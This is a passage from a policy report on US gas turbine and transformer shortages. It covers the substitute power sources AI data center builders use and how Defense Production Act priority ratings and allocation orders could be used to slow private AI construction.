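RMI finds that the busts that followed earlier booms have made transformer executives cautious about new plants, because they doubt that demand will last. Manufacturers also struggle to hire skilled workers, and a new factory can take several years to reach full production. American-made transformers cost an estimated 10% to 25% more than imports, which gives companies another reason to hesitate before building in the United States.

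Electrical steel is a separate bottleneck. Only one American mill makes grain-oriented electrical steel, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). In April 2026, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) listed this steel alongside transformers as essential to national defense.

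Manufacturers can import instead of buying from the domestic mill, but tariffs affect whether they import electrical steel or finished cores. In a Wood Mackenzie model, a 20 MVA step-up transformer assembled in the United States cost $1.41 million with imported steel and $1.36 million with an imported core, because cores from Canada and Mexico could enter without the steel tariff. Imports of the steel have fallen sharply as manufacturers import cores instead. An American factory with room to assemble more transformers may therefore still have to wait for a foreign supplier to cut and stack the steel.

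Most of the announced investment goes into final assembly, RMI notes, with little for steel or copper. The main projects for power transformers start at different times:

| Company and site | Planned output | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | 30% more US production | By 2026 |
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | Its first US plant for large power transformers | Early 2027 |
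| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | The largest US plant for large power transformers | By 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | Units of 10 to 160 MVA, up to 230 kV | 2029 |

POWER Magazine describes the first three. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) gives the size range for the Mississippi plant, and *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) gives its start date. The plant could supply a campus that chose eight 160 MVA units, but not a buyer that needed 345 kV units. Hitachi is also spending CA$270 million to almost triple the output of large transformers at its plant in Varennes, Quebec.

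Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). That is about 11% a year if capacity grows at a steady rate over four years.

Rystad Energy's outlook suggests the shortage could ease sooner. Rystad expects nearly 200 GVA of new transformer manufacturing capacity to come online in 2026, led by the United States. Large substation transformers for American data centers would take up only about 26 GVA a year in the central case. But some of the new capacity may not yield finished transformers, and a plant that makes small units can't switch to 345 kV machines without bigger cranes, ovens and test equipment.

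### Where the shortage is easing

The average wait for a power transformer fell by ten weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and the wait for a step-up unit fell by four. Lead times for distribution transformers had started to fall earlier, after peaking above 100 weeks in 2023, according to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair. Utilities had built up stocks of pole-mounted units and so placed fewer new orders.

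The exception is the three-phase pad-mounted transformer, a ground-level cabinet that serves large buildings and is common at data centers. Its average lead time rose by 16 weeks in the same quarter. Wood Mackenzie expects that shortage to worsen through 2030 while most others shrink:

| Class | Shortage in 2025, units | Forecast for 2030, units |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 7,373 | 1,106 |
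| Generator step-up transformers | 736 | 140 |
| Substation transformers | 5,803 | 2,436 |
| Three-phase pad-mounted | 27,546 | 43,731 |
| Single-phase pad-mounted | 51,670 | 32,971 |
| Pole-mounted | 43,858 | Surplus of 7,915 |

This is a problem for a policy aimed at large transformers, because the units a government could most easily track should become easier to buy. Small transformers may stay scarce for longer, but a government would have to track hundreds of them per campus in a market that shipped 1.5 million distribution units in 2021.

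The forecast dates from September 2025 and depends partly on new factories opening and on weaker demand from solar and wind farms after Congress cut their tax credits. Data centers could easily buy the equipment those projects no longer need. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*, reports that Wood Mackenzie itself now thinks annual sales of electrical equipment to American data centers could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030.

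Yao and Dvorkin estimate how much equipment the grid and its customers will need by 2030, including replacements for old units, convert that into tons of metal, and compare it with the metal likely to be available. If electricity demand grows quickly, the country falls 28.5% short across all the equipment they study, which includes solar inverters and backup power systems. For transformers alone, Tuddenham gives a shortfall of almost 15%, rising to about 25% if a trade disruption cuts off much of the supply of materials. If demand grows modestly, there is no transformer shortage.

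The study uses metal as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity because manufacturers keep much of their production data private, so it could miss a shortage of winders or test bays. Its range of results still shows how much depends on demand growth. Data centers account for up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortfall, so a government that used the equipment queue to slow them down would also shorten the queue if it succeeded.

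Whether the wait for a transformer delays a data center depends on how long the rest of the project takes. An average power transformer arrives 128 weeks, or about 29 months, after it is ordered. If the builder orders it at the start, that falls within the 18 to 36 months that a data center takes to build. Losing a place in the queue would then delay the campus only if the new delivery date fell after the buildings and the grid connection were ready. The biggest units take three to five years, so they could delay a campus even without government interference.

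There is strong evidence that large transformers will remain scarce through 2027, and the shortage is likely to last into 2028, when Hitachi's Virginia plant should be running. A shortage lasting until 2030 is much less certain for transformers than for gas turbines, whose makers already have orders and reservations that far out. A government using transformers to check private AI builders would have the most influence over units of 300 MVA and above in the next two years, and less as each new factory opened.

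## Substitutes for turbines and transformers

A private AI builder that loses its place in the queue for heavy-duty gas turbines can still get power from smaller machines, as many builders already do. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks equipment orders project by project, counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generation at AI data centers. Buyers placed about 20 GW of that in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The total includes some heavy-duty turbines, but recent orders have shifted sharply toward piston engines. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 30 GW would run all the AI chips sold as of 2025.

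A substitute has to supply enough steady power, either on site or over a power line, by the time the chips are ready and at a cost the project can afford. Cost is the easiest of these conditions to meet.

### Why builders can pay more for power

Epoch AI models a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment that runs on grid power. It costs $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the price of the chips and buildings. The model assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14%:

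1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 million MWh a year

At the model's price of $83 per MWh, that electricity costs $590 million, or 7% of the total. The bank BNP Paribas put the cost of on-site gas power at about $175 per MWh, according to Aigazine. The last row below shows an even higher price, three times the grid price.

| Price per MWh | Yearly power bill | Total yearly cost | Increase in total |
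|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (grid) | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | none |
| $175 (on-site gas) | $1.24 billion | $9.15 billion | 8% |
| $250 | $1.77 billion | $9.7 billion | 14% |

The $175 figure is second-hand but plausible. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Epoch AI counts 13% of a building's cost as an annual expense. At that rate, the plant would cost $650 million a year, or $92 per MWh, before fuel and maintenance.

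How much an extra $650 million for power would matter to a builder depends on what it sells. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that a company renting out AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. After $8.5 billion in costs, about $2.5 billion would be left, and the extra power expense would take a quarter of it. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a company selling the output of its own models can earn as much as $100 billion per gigawatt, so the expense would hardly affect it. A public AI project would most want to hold back companies of this second kind. Making their power more expensive would do little, so equipment controls would have to work by delaying them.

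### Smaller turbines, new and used

Pandey and colleagues give lead times and costs for the main alternatives as of December 2025. The costs cover a finished plant. The output column mixes deliveries, capacity and orders, because manufacturers don't report a common measure.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Lead time | Cost per kW | Output | AI data center example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | GE Vernova sold roughly 2–3.5 GW in one quarter | Stargate, Texas, nearly 1 GW |
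| Industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | Caterpillar's Solar brand made about 0.6 GW a year in 2020–2024 | Meta, Ohio, 260 MW |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | INNIO could make 3.5 GW in 2025 | OpenAI, Texas, 2.3 GW |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | A few months | $3,000–4,000 | Bloom Energy was due to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 | Google, Wyoming, 900 MW |

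The first three substitutes cost no more to build than a large combined-cycle plant, which Avanza Energy's *How AI Data Centers Are Driving a $42 Billion Onsite Generation Boom* puts at $2,200–2,500 per kilowatt. Their main disadvantage is the extra fuel they burn.

GE Vernova is supplying 29 aeroderivative turbines to Stargate, the data-center venture that serves OpenAI. Google is installing 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines at an off-grid campus in Armstrong County. Meta's Ohio plant combines 15 industrial turbines of three different models with 15 piston engines, totaling 306 MW, to supply a 200 MW load. Mismatched machines are harder to maintain, and Pandey and colleagues take the mix as a sign that the developer bought whatever could arrive in time.

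New small turbines may no longer be a quick substitute. In October 2025, S&P Global put the lead time for aeroderivative turbines at 12 to 18 months. In December, Pandey and colleagues put it at 18 to 36 months. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues described turbines in general as sold out, with the first open slots after 2030.

Small turbines depend on the same foundries as large ones. Four companies (Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters) make most of the West's turbine blades and vanes. If a government put its heavy-duty turbines first and the foundries made parts for those first, buyers of small turbines could also wait longer.

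New manufacturers might add some supply. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, has designed a 42 MW turbine based on its jet engine. It has sold 1.2 GW of these turbines to the data-center developer Crusoe and aims to make 200 MW in 2027, 1 GW in 2028 and 2 GW in 2029. Boom makes its own blades but buys the metal from other companies. It was still testing the engine when Pandey and colleagues wrote.

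Used turbines are quicker to get than new ones. The developer Fermi America has bought refurbished industrial turbines because they can arrive in less than a year. ProEnergy rebuilds engine cores of a type used on Boeing 747s into generators much like GE Vernova's 57 MW model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided the queue by renting 16 MW turbines small enough to travel by truck. The supply of old engines and rental machines is limited, so the first few builders to need them would benefit most.

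A builder can also buy a place in the queue from a speculator or a failed project. Holbrook and colleagues describe one slot that was resold at 16% above the original price, or 46% after all costs. An AI company could afford that, so a builder displaced by a priority rating could outbid another buyer for a slot, which would weaken the rating. An allocation order could forbid such transfers.

### Piston engines

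A piston engine burns gas in cylinders, much as a car engine burns gasoline. It is the hardest substitute for a government to control because it has so little in common with a turbine. Its parts run at about 600–700°C, cool enough for manufacturers to use mostly cast iron, steel and aluminum, and no single-crystal blades. Utilities also buy few of these engines, which leaves more for data centers.

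The biggest example of engines replacing turbines is a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing equipment. It will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each from Jenbacher, a brand of the Austrian manufacturer INNIO. Wärtsilä, a Finnish company better known for ship engines, has an order for 282 MW of engines for an Ohio data center, according to TechRepublic's *Power Is the New Gold Rush for AI Data Centers*. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Most of the newcomers make piston engines.

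Engine output is growing faster than output of heavy-duty turbines. INNIO expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off* (Owens, 2026) reports that Caterpillar is also bringing back a 10 MW engine it stopped making in 2022. A turbine maker would find it much harder to revive an old model so quickly, since it would still need blades.

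Engine makers also have backlogs. Caterpillar's backlog reached $78 billion in the third quarter, almost double the figure a year earlier, according to *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* (Owens, 2026). That figure covers the whole company, including construction and mining machines, so it is only a loose guide to the wait for an engine. The larger engines can also take up to ten months to install.

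Running hundreds of engines takes a lot of labor. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a 2 GW plant using 5 MW engines would need about 500 of them, including spares. If each needed minor servicing every 2,000 hours, staff would do more than 2,000 services a year, or about 40 a week. The plant also needs electricians, whom the builder wants for the data halls. OpenAI and its partners still chose engines for one of their largest sites.

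### Fuel cells

A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, a California company, has nearly all the data center orders for fuel cells. Its 325 kW units arrive ready-made and need little more than a concrete pad and wiring. *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元* (董) reports that Bloom says it supplied power to an Oracle site in Utah less than two months after announcing the project.

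The higher price of fuel cells is manageable. At the midpoints of the ranges above, they cost $1,650 more per kilowatt than aeroderivative turbines, or about $2.5 billion more for a 1.5 GW plant. Charged at 13% a year, the difference adds $320 million annually, less than 4% of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model.

Supply could be a bigger problem. Utility Dive's *Increasing capacity to meet demand* reported that Bloom was on track for 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Bloom has since said its existing sites could support up to 5 GW, according to MarketBeat. Oracle alone plans to use up to 2.45 GW at Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for OpenAI, which is more than a year of output at the 2 GW rate. Bloom can deliver within months only while it has spare capacity, and a rush of orders from builders who couldn't get turbines would soon use that up.

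Fuel cells' performance at this scale is also in doubt. Bloom Energy (2026) says all the major American cloud companies have approved its systems. Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* concludes from performance data that the systems fall short of Bloom's claims. At the end of 2025, the largest fuel-cell plants in operation produced only tens of megawatts. The power drawn by AI training also fluctuates faster than fuel cells can follow, so Bloom adds supercapacitors, which store and release energy very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation they cite has 58 MW.

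Permits and a late gas pipeline held up Project Jupiter, not a lack of turbines. The developer first planned two gas turbine plants and promised to keep each one's emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level at which a longer federal review applies. New Mexico's regulator found the limits too close to the threshold to enforce. The developer lowered them, but after about 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. The state's supreme court paused the new permit proceeding in August. Holbrook and colleagues don't expect the pipeline to deliver gas before April or May 2027. A government that had taken away Jupiter's turbines in 2025 might not have delayed the campus at all.

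### Solar panels with batteries

Solar power can be built without an air permit, a gas pipeline or a wait for turbines. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. That equals about 70 hours of downtime a year, compared with six hours at the American grid's average of 99.93%.

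A gigawatt would take a great deal more. Suppose panels produce 25% of their maximum output on average, each megawatt takes up seven acres, and the batteries have to cover 16 hours. Ignoring losses, a steady 1 GW load would need:

- 1 GW ÷ 0.25 = 4 GW of panels
- 4,000 MW × 7 acres = 28,000 acres, or about 44 square miles
- 1 GW × 16 hours = 16 GWh of batteries, about 250 times as much as at Sparks

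Even that would not power the campus through several consecutive cloudy days, a limit S&P Global (2026) also notes for its own solar and battery design. The builder would need backup generators or a grid connection, or would have to stop computing. Stopping is less of a problem for training than for a service that customers are using. Some builders already accept less reliable power. At its Atlanta site, Microsoft does without on-site generators and backup batteries for its AI chips because the local grid is dependable.

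Short circuits are also harder to detect on an off-grid solar campus, because circuit breakers need a surge of current to detect them. During a short circuit, turbines and engines supply five to ten times their normal current, while the electronics on batteries and solar panels limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. The builder can add synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that supply the missing surge, but they add cost and are another item to order.

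Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* traced equipment deals and permits and found that about 75% of builders' generating equipment ran on natural gas. Almost no developers planned to build renewables in the short term. This is hard to reconcile with Newkirk and colleagues' finding that solar with batteries is the cheapest option in most of the United States once an earlier start is counted. S&P Global, however, finds gas cheaper when it compares costs alone. Builders evidently prefer gas while they can get it. If a government rationed gas equipment, more of them would probably accept solar's need for land and batteries, especially in sunny states where they had a grid connection for backup.

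### Ways around a large transformer

The simplest way to avoid large transformers is to generate power on site with small machines. At a power factor of 0.85, a 4.25 MW engine needs 5 MVA of transformer capacity. Ten engines could share a 50 MVA unit, which is half the 100 MVA minimum for a large power transformer. A control on large transformers would therefore push builders toward engines.

A campus that stays on the grid has several other options, but there is much less public evidence of AI builders using them than for generators.

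Using more but smaller transformers, such as eight of 160 MVA instead of five of 300 MVA, helps when too few factories can build the largest ones, but not when copper wire or electrical steel is scarce.

Standard designs save engineering and approval time. Tarver quotes 12 to 14 months for a standard transformer, less than half the average wait. A company with several campuses could choose one pair of voltages for all of them and send each transformer to whichever site was ready first, but it would have to pick sites whose utilities use the matching voltage.

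Refurbished transformers reuse the old core and tank, which avoids the wait for electrical steel, but rewinding them still requires new copper wire and skilled winders. Their voltages must also suit the new site, and utilities have good reason to keep old units as spares during a shortage.

Solid-state transformers use semiconductor switches to turn the current on and off thousands of times a second, which allows a much smaller core. They suit the step from a campus's medium-voltage network to the 800-volt direct current planned for newer racks, so they could replace many of the small transformers beside the data halls. They are not a practical replacement for a 345 kV substation transformer, because each switch withstands only a small fraction of that voltage.

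Stockpiling transformers may be the most effective option for a large company. Fifty transformers, enough for ten one-gigawatt campuses, would cost about $500 million at $10 million each, while running those campuses would cost about $85 billion a year on Epoch AI's figures. A builder that expected controls could order early and store the units, and a priority rating on future production would then come too late to stop it. Any public debate about the policy would give builders a reason to stockpile, and their orders would lengthen the queue for everyone else.

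None of these options removes the need for medium-voltage equipment. Holbrook and colleagues think the main constraint on off-grid projects is shifting from generators to transformers, switchgear and the prefabricated rooms that house them. Both off-grid and grid-fed campuses need this equipment, so controlling it would leave developers fewer ways to avoid the restrictions than controlling turbines would. It would also affect far more buyers, since factories, hospitals and apartment buildings use much of the same equipment.

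### How much growth the substitutes could carry

Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants of all kinds to power about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of 2026, and expect that amount to more than double each year for several years. If it exactly doubled, on-site plants would add 3 GW in 2027 and 6 GW in 2028. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies total growth of 17.5 GW a year. With 14% added for cooling and other overheads, the on-site additions would equal about a fifth of that growth in 2027 and two-fifths in 2028. Heavy-duty turbines would provide some of this on-site power.

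Factory plans suggest a similar path. Four manufacturers with published figures could supply:

| Manufacturer | Recent yearly output or capacity | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| INNIO, piston engines | 3.5 GW | 10 GW by 2030 |
| Bloom Energy, fuel cells | 2 GW | 5 GW, no date given |
| Caterpillar's Solar brand, industrial turbines | 0.6 GW | 1.5 GW by 2030 (estimate) |
| Boom Supersonic, aeroderivative turbines | none | 2 GW in 2029 |
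| Total | 6.1 GW | 18.5 GW |

The estimate for Solar multiplies the brand's average output by 2.5, because Caterpillar plans to make 2.5 times as many turbines. New load of 17.5 GW would need about 20 GW of generators a year, including 15% extra for spares. If half the four companies' output went to American data centers, that output could meet 15% of the need now and about 46% around 2030. The table leaves out Caterpillar's piston engines, Wärtsilä, Cummins and GE Vernova's aeroderivatives, so the true share could well be more than half by then.

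The premise that private AI builders need the scarce equipment is therefore weak for heavy-duty turbines, at least for builders willing to go off-grid. It is strongest in 2027 and 2028, while substitutes are still few. It is also stronger for campuses that depend on the grid. Axios' *In the AI boom, this energy company is suddenly flying high* (2026) reports that roughly a third of planned new power capacity for data centers is designed to skip the grid. Most of the planned capacity therefore depends on utilities that still want large turbines and transformers.

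To hold back off-grid campuses for longer, a government would also have to control the substitutes. Fuel cells would be fairly easy to control because one company makes almost all of them. Piston engines would be much harder because many companies make them, for ships and backup generators as well as data centers. Controlling only engines above a minimum size would not work, because data centers can combine many small ones. Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock. Its generators produce only 0.5 MW each, so each deal covers 600 to 1,000 machines.

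A rule based on who uses the power would cover more equipment than a rule based on machine size, but the AI company often doesn't buy the engines. VoltaGrid, which is supplying the Shackelford County campus, owns and runs generators and sells the electricity under long contracts. An allocation order that named only AI companies would not cover it. If the order covered every power supplier, the government would have to trace each engine to its customer.

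## Priority ratings and allocation orders under US law

US law lets the federal government move its own turbine order ahead of private ones. The legal case for refusing turbines to private data centers is much weaker, because the government would have to show that national defense or the country's energy supply required the refusal. Wanting to slow down a competitor would not meet that requirement.

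### What the Defense Production Act allows

A government could intervene in the turbine market in four ways, and the DPA now covers three of them.

| Action | Legal basis | Effect on turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking an order | Section 101 | The maker fills the ranked order before unranked ones, at its normal price |
| Allocating a product | Section 101, often with extra findings | The maker sells only to the buyers, or for the uses, that the government permits |
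| Paying for new capacity | Title III, including section 303 | The maker receives money to expand |
| Seizing goods | None in the current act | The government takes a turbine from its owner |

The act has three titles left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and none of them covers seizure. The original 1950 law had a title on requisitioning property, but that title lapsed in 1953. The government would need another law to seize turbines, and the Constitution would require it to pay the owners.

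Section 101(a) authorizes both ranking and allocation. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may use either as he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." The Energy Department's rules define national defense to include not only weapons but also energy production and construction, space programs, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The definition does not list AI, but a military AI program would qualify, as would a power station.

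Critics think the definition has stretched too far. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool of economic intervention. That breadth would help a government that wanted turbines for a public AI project.

### How a rated turbine order works

Suppose the Energy Department sponsors a public AI project that requires a one-gigawatt campus with its own gas plant. The plant needs four heavy-duty turbines, including a spare, by June 2029. The department would follow its *Energy Priorities and Allocations System* regulations (10 CFR part 217).

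First, the Secretary of Energy must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The regulations count electricity and fuel as energy, but they class a turbine as an industrial resource, which normally falls under the Department of Commerce. Commerce has allowed the Energy Department to extend its ratings to the industrial goods that a rated energy order requires. The simplest approach would be to rate the contract for the whole power station, because the contractor would then have to use the same rating to buy the turbines.

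The rating would probably be DO-F3. DO is the lower of two priority levels, so DX orders take precedence over it, and F3 stands for domestic energy construction. The order must also carry a signature, a statement that it is for national defense use, and a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count).

The turbine maker has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It can turn away a buyer that won't meet its usual terms, so the project would still have to pay the normal deposit. A factory schedule full of unrated orders is not a valid reason to refuse. If the maker could not build the turbines by June 2029 even after moving those orders, it would have to offer the earliest date it could meet.

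A rated order requires the maker to change its production schedule only if it would otherwise miss the required date. If the maker had open production slots for June 2029, no other buyer would lose anything. Without open slots, it would have to delay unrated orders, even if that meant diverting a turbine that was half-built or ready to ship.

Rated orders can also conflict with each other. The maker can't accept a new DO order for a date that would interfere with a DO order it has already accepted. If two accepted DO orders still conflict, the maker must fill the one with the earlier delivery date first. If the delivery dates are the same, it must first fill the order it received first.

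Ratings are common and mostly cover military goods. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reports that federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or almost 1,000 a day. If the Energy Department also rated utilities' turbine orders, the public project would have no priority over those utilities unless it received a DX rating.

The rating then passes down the supply chain. In the regulations' example, a company with a rated order for a substation must use the same rating to buy the transformer. Similarly, the turbine maker would have to put a DO-F3 rating on its orders for blades and discs, and a foundry would have to cast those blades before unrated parts for airliners. Parts for military jets might also carry DO ratings, which would rank equally. If the blades still couldn't arrive in time, the turbine maker would have to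 use any it had in stock.

A rating covers machine tools or a factory expansion only with separate permission. It can therefore change the order in which a foundry does its work, but it adds little to how much the foundry can do.

Under section 707 of the act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A customer whose turbine arrives late because of an order therefore cannot recover damages from the maker for breach of contract. The customer can ask the Energy Department for an exception on grounds of unusual hardship and has 45 days to appeal a refusal. The maker must normally keep following the order in the meantime.

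A manufacturer that willfully disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison for those responsible, or both. The fine is trivial next to the price of a turbine, so the threat of prison or of a court order to comply would matter much more.

### Ordering more turbines than the project needs

A rated order for 40 turbines would hold back private builders far more than an order for four, but Part 217 forbids a buyer to use a rating to get more than it needs or to get delivery earlier than it needs. The Energy Department may also refuse to help a buyer seeking a competitive advantage or an unwarranted share of scarce goods. The government therefore couldn't lawfully rate an order just to keep turbines away from other companies.

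But the project's sponsor decides how large the project is and when it starts, which determines how many turbines it needs. A five-gigawatt campus would need about 15 turbines of 350 MW each, plus a spare:

16 × 350 MW = 5.6 GW

That is more than a quarter of GE Vernova's annual output at a rate of 20 GW a year. The quantity rule would not be an obstacle if the government intended to build the campus. It could easily justify one or two spares, but ten would be harder to justify.

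Even then, for every gigawatt of public computing, a priority rating could divert only about enough turbines to power a gigawatt of private computing. Private computing would lose fewer turbines if the rating also displaced utilities' orders.

### Restricting sales to other buyers

To limit other buyers directly, the government would need an allocation order. Part 217 provides three kinds:

- A set-aside requires a maker to reserve production capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. It could, for example, keep ten turbine slots free in 2030.
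- A directive tells a company to do something or stop doing it. It can ban a particular use of a product or divert the product from one use to another.
- An allotment sets the maximum quantity that may go to a particular use, such as 2 GW of turbines a year for off-grid data centers.

Under these rules, the department can use allocation only if priority ratings can't meet defense needs, or if meeting them that way would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. Its plan must include the objective, the quantities, the start and end dates, and the likely effect on civilian buyers. The department must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, so it could not make GE Vernova give up most of its civilian sales while sparing Siemens Energy. The rules don't give the suppliers' customers similar protection.

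Section 101(b) adds a further test when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that:

1. the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense; and
2. the government can't otherwise meet defense needs for the material without significantly disrupting its normal distribution and causing appreciable hardship.

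The energy secretary must put these findings in writing, and the president must approve them. The wording of the statute requires them only for control of general distribution, not for an ordinary priority rating, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I.

Long waits for gas turbines would support the first finding, but a modest public project would have trouble meeting the second. A one-gigawatt campus needs four turbines, about 8% of the heavy-duty turbines GE Vernova sold in the second quarter of 2026, so a priority rating should be able to supply them without disrupting the whole market. A much larger public project would have a better case for allocation.

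### The separate power over energy equipment

Section 101(c), which Congress added in 1975, also allows ratings and allocation to "maximize domestic energy supplies," without requiring a defense purpose. The government must find that the equipment is scarce, critical and essential to work such as producing energy or building energy facilities. It must also find that the work can't reasonably go ahead without the use of this authority.

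*Materials Allocation and Priority Performance Under Contracts or Orders* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978) requires applicants to describe how much energy the project would produce, which substitutes they could use, how they have already tried to buy the equipment, and how long the project would otherwise take. Higher cost alone is not a good enough reason. If a campus could use piston engines or fuel cells, that would therefore weaken its claim that it must have turbines, even if the substitutes cost more. Long waits for those substitutes would strengthen the claim.

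An older set of rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy Guidance and Delegation of Authorities for Use of Priorities and Allocations* (1980), limits the power to exceptional circumstances. It bars allotments above a project's current needs and directs officials to minimize hardship in the market. Under these rules too, the president must approve any control of general civilian distribution.

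Section 101(c) of the Defense Production Act is poorly suited to slowing private AI because a private data center's gas plant also adds to domestic energy supplies. The plant's builder could therefore apply for a priority rating itself. The Institute for Progress's proposal to use the act to get turbines to AI companies fits the law's purpose better than a proposal to keep turbines away from them.

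The government's best argument for diverting turbines would probably be that a scarce turbine helps produce more electricity in a combined-cycle plant than in an off-grid plant without a steam stage. But that argument would apply to any buyer planning a less efficient plant, and an AI company could answer it by adding a steam turbine.

### Four difficult cases

The government would have a strong legal basis for rating turbine orders for a public AI project. The Defense Department could support the project as a military program, or the Energy Department could rate the project's power station as energy construction. A company could place the rated orders if it was building for an approved program. International sponsorship need not be an obstacle, since the definition of national defense includes military and critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign countries. However, the rules apply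 to transactions in the United States, so turbines made abroad raise separate questions.

A ban on turbine deliveries to private data centers would be much harder to justify. It could be issued as a directive, which can prohibit a use. But the test in section 101(b) concerns the government's need for turbines, not the danger of how another buyer might use them. Officials could argue that excluding one group of customers doesn't control "general" distribution, and that private frontier AI is itself a threat to national defense. A court might defer to the president on the second point because section 101(a) gives him so much discretion. The ban would still be a novel use of a law meant to get supplies to defense programs.

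The government would have a better chance if it reserved turbines for specific public needs and left private builders to compete for the rest. For example, it could set aside half of each maker's slots for military sites, utilities that serve hospitals, and the public AI project. This would slow private AI if the remaining supply were small enough. The government would still have to show that ordinary priority ratings could not meet those needs, and it could not reserve more turbines than those needs required.

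If a ban survived in court, part 217 would help officials enforce it against power companies that own generators on an AI company's behalf. Suppliers can't deliver an item if they have reason to believe the recipient will use it in violation of an order. Officials can inspect sites and demand sales records, which companies must keep for at least three years. The rules also cover transfers between parts of the same company, so a builder couldn't avoid them by buying through a subsidiary.

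Slot reservations are easier to displace. A rated order takes precedence over even a signed purchase contract if the two conflict, so a private builder that has only paid to hold a slot would have no better protection. If the builder sued, the maker could rely on section 707 as a defense.

The government can't put a rating on a reservation of its own, because a rated order has to be a contract or purchase order. It could impose a set-aside if it met the conditions for allocation. It could also authorize a contractor to place rated orders before the main government contract is ready. In deciding whether to allow this, officials consider whether the item has a long lead time, as a turbine does. The contractor would bear the loss if the main contract was never awarded.

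A priority rating is mostly ineffective for obtaining a turbine that has already reached its buyer, because the buyer can refuse a rated order for equipment it acquired only for its own use and has not sold to others in the past two years. A company that resells turbines, however, must accept rated orders up to the quantity it has sold in that period.

The government could try to divert an owner's turbine with a directive, but that would resemble seizure and invite a claim for compensation. Stockpiles may be easier to reach because Title I, as listed in the U.S. Code's *Priorities and Allocations*, prohibits hoarding scarce materials. If the president designated transformers as scarce, a company could not lawfully accumulate more than its business reasonably required. A builder with 50 transformers in storage would have to show real plans for using them, which a large AI company could probably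 do.

### The 2026 money for energy projects

The presidential determinations of April 20, 2026, concern funding, not control of equipment. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers and electrical core steel. It uses section 303, which allows the government to buy goods, promise future purchases and pay for production capacity. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) uses the same section for large-scale energy infrastructure, including the factories that supply it, and neither determination gives one transformer or turbine order priority over another.

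The two determinations could still help officials who wanted to use section 101. Both find that the equipment or infrastructure is essential to the national defense, and the grid determination cites long procurement times and limited domestic capacity, which would be useful evidence of scarcity. The government would still need a separate finding that met section 101(b) or 101(c) before it could control civilian sales.

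Most of the money announced so far has gone elsewhere. Congress provided $1 billion for the DPA in July 2025, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists the following commitments:

| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
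| Transmission in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Total | Up to $592 million |
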